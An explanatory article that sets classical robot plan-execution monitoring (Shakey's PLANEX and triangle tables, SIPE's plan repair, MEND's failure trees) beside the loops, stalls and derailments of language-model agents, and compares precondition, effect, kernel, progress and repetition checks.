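# Plan execution monitoring in classical robotics and the loops and derailments of language-model agents

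## Plans, monitors and the ways an agent gets stuck

Execution monitoring means comparing what a plan requires to be true with what a robot or program observes while carrying it out. The practice dates from the early 1970s. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a program that ran a mobile robot's plans, repeated failed steps and called for a new plan when the old one could no longer work. Language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out, became widely known in 2023 through AutoGPT, an open-source program that let a model pursue a goal with little human help. They soon had a reputation for repeating themselves, stopping before they finished or wandering off task. Planning research has remedies for problems that look very similar. Whether those remedies suit language-model agents depends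 on what the agent could observe, what anyone had predicted, and whether an alarm would have led to a different next step.

### Actions, plans and world models

In classical planning, an action is described mainly by its preconditions, which must be true before an agent can carry it out, and its effects, which are the statements it should make true or false. The university lecture *Planning and Acting in the Real World II* (Lascarides, 2020) uses the example of a trip to the airport. Taking a taxi requires cash and a taxi at the starting point; afterwards the cash is gone and the taxi is at the destination. Driving requires a car at the starting point and leaves it at the destination.

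A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, either because they were true at the start or because an earlier action made them true. In one of the lecture's plans, a traveller first drives from home to the long-term car park, then takes the shuttle to the terminal. The second step requires a shuttle at the car park. It also requires the traveller to be there, which is unstated in the lecture, and the drive meets that requirement.

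A planner works this out using a world model, the system's stored description of its surroundings. The model can be wrong about a fact, as when it places the car at home but a relative has borrowed it. The action descriptions can also be wrong. The lecture's description of driving doesn't mention a battery, fuel or keys, so the planner would still plan to drive a car with a flat battery. Fritz (2005), in the survey *Execution Monitoring*, traces this difficulty to John McCarthy, who named it the qualification problem in 1977. The problem is that nobody can list every condition under which an action has its intended effect, so a plan that is correct according to the model can still fail.

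An agent whose plan has failed can either replan or repair the plan. Replanning means making a new plan from the present state, for instance taking a taxi all the way to the airport. Plan repair changes only the broken part, so the traveller takes a taxi to the car park and keeps the shuttle. As Fritz recounts, Nebel and Koehler showed in 1995 that modifying a plan is as hard in the worst case as planning from scratch, and that insisting on the smallest possible change can make it harder. Still, several repair programs were much faster than planning from scratch in practice, one of them by up to four orders of magnitude on its test problems. Some robot systems try both in turn. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes one, SS-Replan, that first keeps the unexecuted part of the plan, including its choice of objects and grasps, and recomputes only positions and movements. If that yields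 no plan within a time limit, the program relaxes the restriction.

### The cycle of a language-model agent

A language-model agent can run without any of this apparatus. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that works on the user's own machine:

1. The agent program, meaning the ordinary code around the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
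2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the agent program run a named function with given arguments.
3. The agent program runs the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and responds again.

The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Control then returns to the user, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. If the history grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

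When such an agent books an airport taxi, it calls a booking tool, and the text that comes back joins the history. Nothing in this cycle requires the agent to state before the call that a taxi should be at the door by eight. Bolin's sample function definitions give a name, a description and parameters. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, also allows a schema for the output and optional notes on how the tool behaves. An output schema fixes the form of a reply, for example that a booking reference is a string of text. It doesn't specify what the booking should have changed in the world, and the protocol lists no field for preconditions or effects.

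A model may write down a prediction and compare it with the result, and a designer can require this. But the cycle also runs without a prediction, and then a monitor has nothing to compare the result with.

### Loops, stalls and derailments

An agent is in a loop when it repeats an action, or a short cycle of actions, with no change that matters to the goal, like a traveller who keeps turning the key of the dead car. An agent has stalled when it stops acting towards the goal without having reached it or reported failure. A traveller who sits in the driver's seat and does nothing has stalled, unless they have told someone that the trip is off. An agent has derailed when it keeps acting, in varied ways, but no longer in service of the assigned task, as when the traveller goes into the garage for jump leads, notices the mess and spends the morning putting up shelves.

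Looking for the jump leads was still part of the trip because they would start the car, but the shelves had nothing to do with the journey. A detour belongs to the task as long as its effects help bring about, through further actions, a condition that the goal still needs. Telling such a detour from a derailment requires knowing what each action is for, so a derailment is harder than a loop to recognise from a list of actions.

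Loops can also be hard to identify, because sensible agents often repeat themselves. For example, a program might ask a slow server every thirty seconds whether a job has finished. Each call and reply is the same, even though the job may be progressing. The polling becomes a loop once the job has failed. Telling the two situations apart requires either checking the job itself or setting a deadline based on how long such jobs usually take.

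A flaky test is a software test that passes on some runs and fails on others although the code has not changed. Running it again after a failure is reasonable, but only up to a point. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the code is broken, so that every run fails, and that otherwise each run fails half the time. After three failures in a row, the probability that the code is broken is about 47 per cent. After five it is 78 per cent, and after ten it is 99 per cent, so an eleventh run could hardly change any decision. These numbers are invented, but with any such numbers another run becomes less useful as the failures accumulate.

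Searching the same room twice can look like a loop when it isn't one. Say the traveller looks for the car keys in the kitchen, finds nothing, and looks again after a relative has emptied a bag onto the table. The action is the same and the result may be too, but the first search was no longer good evidence that the keys weren't in the kitchen. Only a record of what had moved since then would show that.

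"Loop" here describes an agent's behaviour, but some work on agents uses the word more narrowly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path in an agent's code that can keep triggering costly operations with no effective limit. Their analysis tool examined 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. An agent that makes the same useless call forty times before hitting a step limit has looped in the behavioural sense, but it does not have this fault. Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude lack of progress that cannot be detected from the code alone, so their count does not measure how often agents repeat themselves without progress.

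### Five checks and what each must observe

The monitors in both traditions are mostly built from five kinds of test.

| Check | When it runs | What it must observe | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition check | Before an action | Whether the action's listed preconditions hold now | Repair the plan or replan |
| Effect check | After an action | The state afterwards, set against effects stated in advance | Retry, repair or replan |
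| Kernel check | Between actions | Whether the conditions for some remaining part of the plan hold | Continue from that part; replan if there is none |
| Progress check | At set intervals | A measure of distance to the goal, and a clock or step count | Halt the action and replan |
| Repetition check | At each new action | A record of earlier actions and their results | Warn the model, block the action or end the run |

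The precondition check misses the flat battery, because the car is at home as required and no precondition mentions the battery. The effect check detects the failure as soon as the drive should have taken place, because the car is still in the driveway instead of at the car park. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a simple form of this check. Each action's definition lists variables with their expected values, and after the action the monitor compares these with the observed state. The designer chooses which effects to list.

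A kernel is the set of statements that must be true at a given point for the rest of the plan to work. For the shuttle ride, the kernel is that the traveller and a shuttle are both at the car park. If a neighbour gives the traveller a lift there, the kernel holds even though the drive never happened, and the plan can resume at its second step. Checking the whole remaining plan also catches problems earlier. If the operator cancels the shuttle while the traveller is still at home, a check on the next action alone would let the traveller drive to the car park and discover the problem there. A check on the whole remaining plan would detect it as soon as the world model included the cancellation. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) computes such conditions by starting at the goal and working backwards through the plan. If the current state satisfies any of them, execution continues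 from the matching step. Otherwise, the system has to replan.

Classical systems often combined these tests. SIADEX, a planner covered in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), checks an action's preconditions before it runs and its effects afterward. It also checks whether the dependencies between the plan's steps are still consistent. It tries local repairs first and replans only if those fail.

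A progress check doesn't need a description of what each action should do, but someone has to choose a measure of progress. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) gives the example of code that checks whether a running action is stuck, failing or taking too long. For a car on the road, distance to the airport works as a measure. Many tasks have no such obvious number, and *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Robometer that learns a progress score from expert labels and from comparisons of successful and failed runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a much cruder test for language-model agents, which checks whether the agent's state has stayed the same for *k* steps. That test would wrongly flag an agent that is polling while it waits, and it would miss the traveller in the garage, because the state changes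 with every shelf.

Repetition checks are the easiest to add to an agent program, since the program already handles every call. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each tool name and its arguments to a short fingerprint, keeps the latest 20 and reportedly catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula in which a loop exists at step *t* if there are steps *i* < *j* ≤ *t* with hash(action*ᵢ*) = hash(action*ⱼ*) and *j* − *i* ≤ *W*, where *W* is the size of the window. Taken literally, this fires on the second identical call, so it would flag the second search of the kitchen. The formula also doesn't take results into account. OpenClaw, another agent program, does so by warning about repeated calls but blocking them only when their outcomes are also identical. It has a separate detector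 for known polling tools. The main switch for these detectors is off by default.

A step limit does not belong among the five. It ends a run after, say, 50 steps, whatever has happened in them.

### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

A check can be tested against a particular failure for detection, diagnosis and recovery. Detection means the check fires, and the test records at which step. Diagnosis means its output identifies what is wrong, as "the battery is flat" does and "the car has not moved" does not. Recovery means the standard response changes what happens next. Fritz's survey divides the work similarly but adds a step between diagnosis and replanning to decide whether a discrepancy matters to the plan. Here that step counts as part of detection, since a check that fires on harmless differences raises false alarms.

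An agent can detect a failure and still not recover from it. Fritz gives an example based on a real soccer robot, in which a blown fuse disables the kicking device. The robot stands in front of the goal with the ball and triggers a kick. The monitor detects the failure because the ball is still there, contrary to the prediction. The system then replans and chooses the same kick, because according to its model kicking is still the best way to score, although the robot could have pushed the ball in. Fritz judged that none of the repair and replanning methods surveyed up to that point would ever leave this cycle, and that they lacked a step that corrects the model before planning resumes.

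Suppose a planner is a fixed function *P*(*s*, *g*, *A*) of the believed state *s*, the goal *g* and the action descriptions *A*. If a failed action leaves *s* unchanged, and nobody alters *g* or *A*, the planner returns the same plan. Detecting the failure doesn't change any of these inputs, but diagnosing it can, by recording that the kicker is broken or by adding a charged battery to the preconditions of driving. Blocking an action after several failures changes *A* without a diagnosis, but it risks ruling out an action that would have worked on the next try.

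That risk is real because retrying is often right. The course slides *Planning and Acting* show an agent painting a chair. If the monitor finds that the chair is not yet red, the agent applies another coat, so it persists without being explicitly programmed to. According to the slides, a similar repeating plan will eventually work "unless action always fails". Whether retrying helps an agent or traps it therefore depends on why the action failed.

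The formal argument does not hold for a language-model agent, because each failure joins the history and the model never receives exactly the same input twice. Still, nothing guarantees that it will choose a different action. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data whose program detected repeated calls and told the model to summarise. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the repetition in 12 of the 14 cases. In a separate test with simulated models, one built to respond to the instruction stopped at its fourth turn, while one built to resist it continued to the call limit however many times it was told. The simulated models behaved as designed, so the only real evidence is the 14 cases, which is a small number. Those cases also involve a model that tended to keep calling tools when it should have finished, and telling such a model to summarise is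 a good remedy. An agent that is stuck before reaching its goal needs another way to get there, which a summary does not provide.

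## Shakey and PLANEX, 1971 to 1972

PLANEX, the program that carried out plans for a mobile robot named Shakey, could often find another way to a goal without making a new plan. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. As Nilsson recounts in *Shakey the Robot* (1984), they completed one version in 1969 and a more powerful one in 1971. PLANEX was part of the 1971 version.

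Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors called cat-whiskers that signalled when it bumped into something. It could push boxes with a bar at its front. Computers elsewhere controlled it by radio. Shakey worked in real rooms, but the researchers had simplified them with plain painted boxes and lighting that left almost no shadows.

The software had several levels. Low-level actions rolled the vehicle or tilted its camera. Ready-made routines at the next level handled larger actions, such as going to a box or pushing it to a door. The planner, STRIPS, combined these routines into plans, and PLANEX, at the top, selected which routine to run next.

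The world model was a set of statements in formal logic, each recording a fact such as the robot's coordinates, the room a box was in, or the rooms a door joined. *Research and Applications*, the final report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues for the year to October 1971, lists a model of 170 statements for one experiment, which was large for its day. PLANEX used a theorem prover to check whether a statement followed from the model. It never examined the rooms directly, so it could detect only what the action routines had already sensed and recorded.

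Those routines also did some monitoring. After every movement, the software increased its estimate of how far off the robot's recorded position might be. Once the estimate passed a tolerance, a routine photographed a nearby landmark, such as a doorjamb, and corrected the recorded position. Raphael and colleagues wanted each routine to fix the errors it could itself and leave the rest to PLANEX, then to STRIPS if PLANEX could not fix them.

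### Kernels, computed backwards from the goal

When STRIPS found a plan, it had also proved that each action's preconditions would hold when its turn came and that the goal would hold at the end. PLANEX reused those proofs. For a plan of *n* actions, let *Uᵢ* be the statements that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of action *i*, let *Aᵢ* be the statements that action *i* adds to the model, and let *G* be the statements used to prove the goal. Fikes defined the kernels by starting at the end:

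*Kₙ₊₁* = *G*

*Kᵢ* = *Uᵢ* ∪ (*Kᵢ₊₁* \ *Aᵢ*), for *i* = *n*, …, 1

The last kernel contains the conditions that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the conditions its action needs, plus any the next kernel needs that the action does not supply.

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) give the example of a robot fetching a box from the next room. The robot is in room R1, the box is in R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. The two-step plan is to go through D1 into R2 and then push the box through D1 into R1.

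- Kernel 3, after the last action, says that the object is a box and is in R1.
- Kernel 2, before the push, says that the robot and the object are both in R2 and that D1 connects the rooms. It also says that the object is a box, since the goal needs this and pushing does not make it so. It drops the statement that the box is in R1, because the push will supply that.
- Kernel 1, before the robot sets off, says that the robot is in R1, the object is in R2, D1 connects the rooms and the object is a box.

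If kernel *i* is true and the actions have their listed effects, the plan can run from action *i* to the goal. The kernel contains the preconditions of action *i*, so that action can start. When it finishes, every statement in kernel *i* + 1 is true. The action either added the statement or left it unchanged from kernel *i*, and STRIPS had already checked that the action does not delete any statement carried over this way. The same reasoning applies to the next action.

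Fikes described kernels as giving necessary and sufficient conditions for success, but Raphael and colleagues qualified this in a footnote. A kernel's statements come from the particular proof STRIPS happened to find, and the same precondition may have other proofs. A kernel can therefore be false even though the rest of the plan would still work, and PLANEX might then unnecessarily go back to an earlier step or replan.

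### The triangle table and the scan

A statement needed late in the plan appears in many kernels, so testing each kernel separately would mean proving the same statements repeatedly. Because theorem proving was slow, PLANEX stored all the kernels in one table. John Munson, a colleague at SRI, had suggested trying a tabular format. Fikes called it an execution table, and by 1972 it was called a triangle table. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) considered the format as a possible robot-programming language.

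For the box-fetching plan, the statements that matter fall into place like this:

| Row | 0: true from the start | 1: added by going through the door | 2: added by pushing the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: needed to go through the door | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| 2: needed to push the box | Box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| 3: needed for the goal | The object is a box | | Box in R1 |

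Each statement sits in the row of the action that needs it and the column of the action that supplies it. Kernel *i* is the rectangle formed by row *i* and every row below it, in columns 0 to *i* − 1. Kernel 1 is all of column 0, kernel 2 is the lower two rows of columns 0 and 1, and kernel 3 is the bottom row.

The push also leaves the robot in R1. The full 1972 table includes this effect but does not mark it as needed, because the goal concerns only the box. PLANEX checks only marked statements, so it would report success if the box were in R1 but the robot had ended up in the corridor. A monitor that compared every predicted effect with the model would report a discrepancy.

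A statement in row *i* and column *j* belongs to every kernel from *j* + 1 to *i*. Fikes's scan uses this to rule out several kernels with one failed proof:

1. Start with the highest kernel, *k* = *n* + 1.
2. Test the cells of kernel *k* that have not yet had a test in this scan, roughly from the bottom row upwards and from left to right.
3. If a cell in column *j* fails, go down to kernel *j*, because all the kernels between it and *k* contain the failed cell. If *j* is 0, no kernel can be true, so call STRIPS for a new plan.
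4. If everything in kernel *k* is true, stop with success when *k* = *n* + 1. Otherwise carry out action *k* and begin a new scan.

Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other scan that always finds the highest true kernel would test fewer cells on average.

They described the strategy as optimistic because it first checked whether the robot had finished, then whether it was one action away, and so on. The plan's order mattered only through the kernels. PLANEX skipped unnecessary actions and went back if an earlier result no longer held. It could also correct some bad planning. STRIPS occasionally produced a detour in which one action exactly undid another. The state was the same before and after the detour, so the kernel after it was already true, and PLANEX left both actions out.

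### Three boxes and a closed door

Fikes illustrated the method with a longer task, which he presented as an anticipated scenario rather than the record of a robot run. The robot must arrange three boxes so that B1 is next to B2 and B2 is next to B3. The robot, B1 and B2 are in room R1, and B3 is in R2.

The model contains three errors. It has B1 in the wrong place, when B1 is in fact already next to B2. It has no record of another box, B5, which stands in the robot's way. And it describes D1, the door between R1 and R2, as open when it is closed. From this model STRIPS produces the following plan:

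1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go into R2.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 into R1.
6. Push B3 to B2.

The plan has six actions and therefore seven kernels. In its first scan, PLANEX starts with the goal and cannot prove that B1 is next to B2. That statement is in column 2 of the bottom row, so kernels 3 to 7 are all eliminated at once. Kernel 2 fails because the robot is not next to B1. Kernel 1 includes the false statement that D1 is open, but the kernel holds according to the model, so PLANEX starts the routine that goes to B1.

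On the way, the robot bumps into B5. The routine backs the robot off a little, takes a picture, adds B5 to the model and returns control to PLANEX.

The second scan gives the same result as the first. B5 is now in the model, but no statement in the table mentions it. PLANEX sends the robot to B1 again because, as Fikes points out, none of the table's truth values has changed. This time the routine plans a route around B5, so the robot reaches the place where the model puts B1 and touches nothing. Another picture shows where B1 is, and the routine corrects the model.

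In the third scan, the theorem prover finds that B1 is next to B2. B3 is still not next to B2, so kernel 7 fails. Kernel 6 fails because B3 is not in R1 and the robot is not beside B3. Kernels 5 and 4 fail because the robot is not in R2. Kernel 3 is true, so PLANEX skips the push in step 2 and sends the robot to R2.

An effect check on step 1 would have found that the step had failed for the second time, because it should have put the robot next to B1 and had not. An executive that required this effect would have sent the robot on a third trip to push a box that was already in position. The kernel check lets the robot move on because nothing left in the plan needs it to be next to B1.

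At D1 the robot finds the door closed, and the routine records this. The fourth scan rules out kernels 7 and 6 as before. It then reaches row 5, which lists what the robot needs to push B3 back into R1, including an open door. That requirement is in column 0, so no kernel is left and PLANEX calls STRIPS.

PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. Reaching any of them would put the robot back on the old plan, so STRIPS doesn't have to plan all the way to the original goal. It finds a plan that makes kernel 6 true, in which the robot goes through a third room, R3, into R2, then pushes B3 back through R3 into R1. PLANEX carries out these five actions using a separate table, then returns to the original one. The only condition still unmet there is that B3 be next to B2, so PLANEX runs step 6, and a final scan confirms success. Because this reuses the end of the old plan, it is closer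 to plan repair than to planning from scratch.

Only the last of the six original actions had the effect STRIPS had planned. Steps 1 and 3 failed, and PLANEX never ran the other three from the original table. The old plan was still useful because its kernels recorded what each stage was for.

The scenario also shows how late an error can be detected. The door had been closed from the beginning, but every kernel that PLANEX acted on before the robot got there assumed it was open. Scanning more often would not have helped, because the model changed only when the robot reached the door, so detecting the error sooner would have required an earlier observation of the door.

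### A blocked door and a plan with free parameters

By 1972 PLANEX could also change the objects and rooms in a plan. STRIPS now generalised each plan by replacing its particular boxes, doors and rooms with parameters. Some parameters had to be restricted, because an action might work only between two particular rooms. To find these restrictions, STRIPS repeated the original precondition proofs with the parameters and kept the restrictions that the proofs required. In the box-fetching plan, the robot still has to enter the room that contains the box, but it can then push the box into any adjoining room, not just the one the robot came from.

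STRIPS generalised its plans mainly so that it could store them and use them as building blocks for new ones. The generalised plan also gave PLANEX some freedom during execution. It fixed the parameters that the goal mentioned and left the others open, so that the scan could look for any values that made a kernel true.

Raphael and colleagues describe an experiment that uses this freedom. The robot must push a particular box in front of the door between the clock room and the computer room, on the clock-room side. It starts elsewhere and has to cross a "mystery room", the only room whose contents the system doesn't know. The plan is to go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

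While the robot is in the mystery room, the researchers place an unexpected box in front of the door to the clock room. The movement routine takes a picture before setting off, because the room's contents are unknown, and finds that the path is blocked. A second vision routine works out the object's size and position, names it BOX3, and records that it blocks the door. PLANEX then looks for a kernel that is still true. No later kernel is true, but the first becomes true again with different values. From the mystery room, the robot can go to the door of the computer room, go through it, go to the door between the computer room and the clock room, go through that one, and push the box into place to block it. The plan keeps the same five steps in the same order, with different doors and rooms.

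Raphael and colleagues were still planning this experiment when they wrote their report. The following year, Fikes and colleagues wrote that they had run and filmed it, and they confirmed that new parameter values got the robot round the blocked door.

The method worked because the detour had the same form as the plan. The robot also had an action for pushing an obstacle away from a door, and using it to clear BOX3 might also have worked. But the plan had no such step and only STRIPS could have added one, so PLANEX could not have found this solution by choosing different values.

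Some planning researchers still use the 1972 techniques. A blog post named after the 1972 paper *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* describes a 2026 method that combines the paper's generalisation of plans with backwards reasoning from the goal. According to the post, a self-described advertisement for the work, the resulting policies outperform the best existing planning methods.

### Why not plan again after every action?

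Fikes and colleagues acknowledged that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after each action. They rejected the idea as obviously requiring too much computation.

On the group's PDP-10 computer, STRIPS took just over two minutes to find a four-action plan and about twelve and a half minutes to find a seven-action plan. With stored plans, it solved the longer problem in three minutes, using six actions, and also found an eleven-action plan that it could not find without them. But even at two minutes each time, planning again after each of the first six actions in a seven-action plan would have added about twelve minutes. The delay might have been shorter, because the remaining problem usually gets easier as the robot approaches its goal.

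An executive that replanned after every action would have little need for kernels, because it would have no remaining plan to check. The planner would start each time from the current model.

A language-model agent that makes one tool call at a time has much the same form, except that it can request a call without checking the call's preconditions. STRIPS had to prove an action's preconditions before it could add the action to a plan.

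Replanning would not by itself prevent repetition either. If STRIPS had made a new plan after the robot hit B5 in the three-box scenario, it could have returned the same plan with the same first action. The description of going to B1 requires only that the robot and B1 are in the same room, which was still true despite B5.

### How PLANEX can loop

PLANEX chooses its next action by testing the table's statements against the current model. It keeps no count of attempts and no record of earlier scans, and it resets the scan's variables each time. If an action fails without changing which of the table's statements are true, the next scan finds the same highest true kernel, and PLANEX chooses the same action again. The robot can repeat that action forever unless something else in the model changes how it runs. This behavior is inferred from the published algorithm, and Shakey is not known to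 have shown it.

In Fikes's scenario, PLANEX orders the same action twice, and the second attempt goes differently only because the movement routine has recorded B5 and can plan a route around it. If the routine had backed away from B5 without recording it, the next scan would have chosen the same action, the routine would have computed the same route, and the robot would have hit the same box.

A longer loop can arise even when the table does change. Suppose someone has bolted B3 to the floor before step 5, in which the robot pushes it through the door. The model could wrongly list B3 as pushable, since the vision routine that found BOX3 assumed that new boxes were pushable. When Shakey met an immovable object, its low-level software backed it off by six inches. If the model then recorded that the robot was no longer next to the box, PLANEX would send it back. The kernel for the push would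 become true again, the push would fail, and the robot would back away. Each action would be reasonable given the state before it, and going to the box would succeed every time. The cycle would continue until something removed the statement that B3 is pushable.

A repetition check that compared only the latest action with the one before it would miss this cycle because the two actions alternate, so it would need a longer record. A strict check could also do harm. In the three-box scenario, PLANEX orders the robot to go to B1 twice in succession, with the same truth values throughout the table. A rule against second attempts would have prevented the second trip, which leads to the discovery that B1 is already in place.

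The useful repeat differs from the useless one because the model has gained a box that affects the route, a change the table does not record. A monitor could detect such changes by comparing the whole model before and after a failure, but it would need a way to distinguish the changes that matter. Shakey's model included the number of pictures taken and an estimate of position error that grew with every movement, so a literal comparison would find something new after almost every attempt, even if the robot kept hitting the same box. A retry limit would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the number.

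Fikes and colleagues discuss a related problem in section 8.3 of their paper, which covers forms of learning they had not yet built. They consider an action that consistently fails to produce an effect listed in its description. They suggest that the system might remove the effect from the description, restrict the preconditions to the circumstances in which the effect does occur, or change the action routine so that it works as described. They give no algorithm for any of these, and they remark that the problem arises only with real robots, not simulated ones.

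The first two changes would alter what STRIPS and PLANEX expect. If the description of going to a box no longer included ending up next to it, a new table could not rely on that action to make a later push possible, and STRIPS would have to find another way. The old table would keep producing the same choice until the system rebuilt it. None of the three changes would be right for the bolted box, because the description of pushing already requires a pushable object and the error is in the model's information about B3. The count of failed pushes would be the same whether the description, the routine or the model was at fault, so the system would still have to diagnose the failure to determine which to correct.

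## SIPE and the repair of broken plans

PLANEX could skip steps of a plan, repeat them or run them with different objects, but only STRIPS could add a step. David Wilkins, also at SRI, built SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring), a planner that could rewrite part of a plan during execution and keep the rest. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) described six general repair actions, and *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) described eight.

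### The reasons inside a plan

SIPE expands a broad goal in stages into detailed actions. The finished plan also contains the reasons for those actions. Suppose a robot has to put block A on block C, which must have nothing on top of it. If C is already clear, the robot does not need to clear it, but SIPE still records the condition in the plan as a "phantom", Wilkins's word for a goal that is already true and has to stay true. A link named MAINSTEP runs from the phantom to the step that depends on it, which in this case is moving A onto C.

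The link shows how long the condition must hold. If another block lands on C before the move, the plan needs repair. After the move, C isn't clear because A is on it, but no later step needs it to be clear, so the plan needs no repair. Kernels contain much the same information, but Fritz points out that PLANEX used it only to judge whether some part of the plan would still work, while SIPE also used it to decide what to change.

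SIPE also records why it chose one method over another. In one of Wilkins's examples, John has to get to the airport, and the rule for taking a taxi applies only if he has no car or his car is broken. SIPE calls this kind of condition a "precondition" and never tries to make it true. If news arrives that the car works after all, the taxi would still get John to the airport, but the condition for choosing it no longer holds. SIPE therefore removes everything it had planned on the assumption that the car was broken, from looking up a taxi company onwards, and restores the goal of getting him to the airport. The planner can then have him drive.

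### From a new fact to a repaired plan

After each action, SIPE prompts the user to report anything unexpected. The user can enter a statement that has become true, false or unknown. SIPE compares it with what the plan predicted, then applies its deductive rules to find what else must have changed.

Next, SIPE adds an imaginary action named Mother Nature to the plan, just after the real action, and lists the unexpected facts as its effects. SIPE treats the real action as having worked and the surprise as a separate event that followed it, so it doesn't have to work out whether the surprise came before, during or after the action's own effects. It then goes through the rest of the plan, redoing its deductions at each step, and looks for six kinds of problem. In most of the examples below, the robot is building a tower by putting B on C and then A on B.

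| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not achieved | The robot has just put B on C, but B is not there | REDO adds the missing result as a new goal |
| Previous phantom not maintained | Something covers C before B gets there | REINSTANTIATE looks for another suitable object; failing that, RETRY turns the phantom into a goal |
| Process node using unknown variable as argument | The robot must go to a location that has become unknown | INSERT-CONDITIONAL adds a test of whether the location is known |
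| Future phantom no longer true | D lands on B, which must be clear when A's turn comes | RETRY |
| Future precondition no longer true | John's car turns out to work | REINSTANTIATE; failing that, POP-REDO removes the steps that relied on the precondition and restores their goal |
| Parallel postcondition not true | At the end A is on B, but B is on the table | INSERT-PARALLEL adds a goal for each missing result |

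The other two repair actions are INSERT, which adds new steps to the plan, and POP-REMOVE, which removes steps that a lucky event has made unnecessary. Several of the repairs only add goals. SIPE then calls its ordinary planner, which finds actions to achieve those goals and checks that the actions don't interfere with the rest of the plan.

Wilkins gives a transcript of a session in which the goal is to put A on C and, in parallel, any blue block on any red block. There are two blue blocks, B1 and B2, and two red ones, R1 and R2. R1 is on B1, so B2 is the only blue block free to move. SIPE plans to put A on C and B2 on R2. While A is being moved, the user reports that block D is now on R2.

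From this one fact SIPE deduces that D is no longer on the table and that R2 is no longer clear. The plan contains the phantom "R2 is clear", and its MAINSTEP link points to the move of B2, which hasn't happened yet. The problem is therefore a "previous phantom not maintained", so SIPE tries REINSTANTIATE. It drops the choice of R2, looks for another clear red block and finds R1. The change causes no new problems, so the plan continues with B2 going onto R1.

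In a second session, the goal rules out R1, so REINSTANTIATE fails. RETRY turns "R2 is clear" into a goal, and the planner adds a step that puts D back on the table. The robot can then put B2 on R2 as planned.

PLANEX might have managed the first repair, since it could also try new values for a plan's parameters. Wilkins called this ability a weak version of REINSTANTIATE. The second repair adds a step to clear an obstacle, and PLANEX could not add such a step by itself when BOX3 blocked the door. Wilkins doubted that restarting a detailed plan from another point would often help. For example, a plan might send the robot to a block's location to pick it up. If the robot then drops the block, the same plan works again only if the block lands where it started.

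REINSTANTIATE changes only one variable at a time, and it rejects any change that causes a new problem, even a smaller one, because SIPE cannot compare how serious two sets of problems are. Whether to try it also depends on the task. A robot that drops a screw should probably take another from the hopper instead of searching the floor, but that would be the wrong choice if the object were irreplaceable. Wilkins expected little from general repairs without knowledge of the task. He had designed, but not implemented, a language in which users could supply that knowledge.

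### Facts that arrive ready-made

SIPE can begin all of this only after someone has given it the right fact in the right form. It accepts predicates, which are statements such as "D is on R2" that relate named things. Wilkins left aside the problem of turning a camera's images into such statements, which he called the "pixels to predicates" problem, though he thought solving it would be crucial to controlling a real robot with a planner like SIPE. Speed was part of the difficulty, because a robot can't wait ten minutes for its vision program while the world changes.

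In the recorded sessions, the user checks whether actions had their listed effects. If the user reports nothing, SIPE assumes that they did, so its own work begins only after the user has detected a problem. SIPE also assumes that nothing is wrong beyond what the user reports and what follows from it. When told that A is not on B, it infers that B is clear, but it doesn't send the robot to check whether B is still where it was.

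SIPE could also loop, because it did not check whether the same error kept leading to the same repair. Wilkins remarked that simple checks could be added if this became a problem. If B stuck to the robot's gripper, REDO would restore the goal after each failure and the planner would choose the same action again, much as the soccer robot kept choosing to kick. The Mother Nature device makes this loop harder to escape because it treats every failure as something that happened after a successful action, so repeated failures never count against the description of the action.

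### Srinivas and the reasons for failure

Some years before SIPE, Srinivas's (1977) thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Error Recovery in Robot Systems*, concentrated on what goes wrong in the action itself. It described MEND, a program for a Jet Propulsion Laboratory robot that had an arm, two television cameras and a laser rangefinder. Srinivas objected that planners treated the state after a failure like any other starting point. If the robot's hand bumped into a rock it was meant to grasp, a planner could have the robot locate the rock again and move its hand again. That might work, but the planner could not recognise that if the arm had simply missed its target, the robot only needed to move its hand again.

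MEND divides the reasons for failure into four classes:

- An operational error lies in carrying out the action, as when the arm strays from its planned path.
- An information error means that the action used wrong data, such as an inaccurate location for the rock.
- A precondition error means that something the robot could have made true was false, as when it closes its hand and the rock is not between the fingers.
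- A constraint error means that something the robot cannot change was false, as when the rock is too heavy to move.

To find the reason, MEND builds a failure tree. The root is the goal that the robot did not achieve, followed by the action that should have achieved it, and then that action's possible reasons for failure. An information error leads back to the earlier action that supplied the data, and a precondition error leads back to the action that should have made the condition true. Those actions have their own possible reasons for failure, so each path through the tree is a chain of possible causes. MEND then uses its checks, its sensors and the record of past actions to rule out paths.

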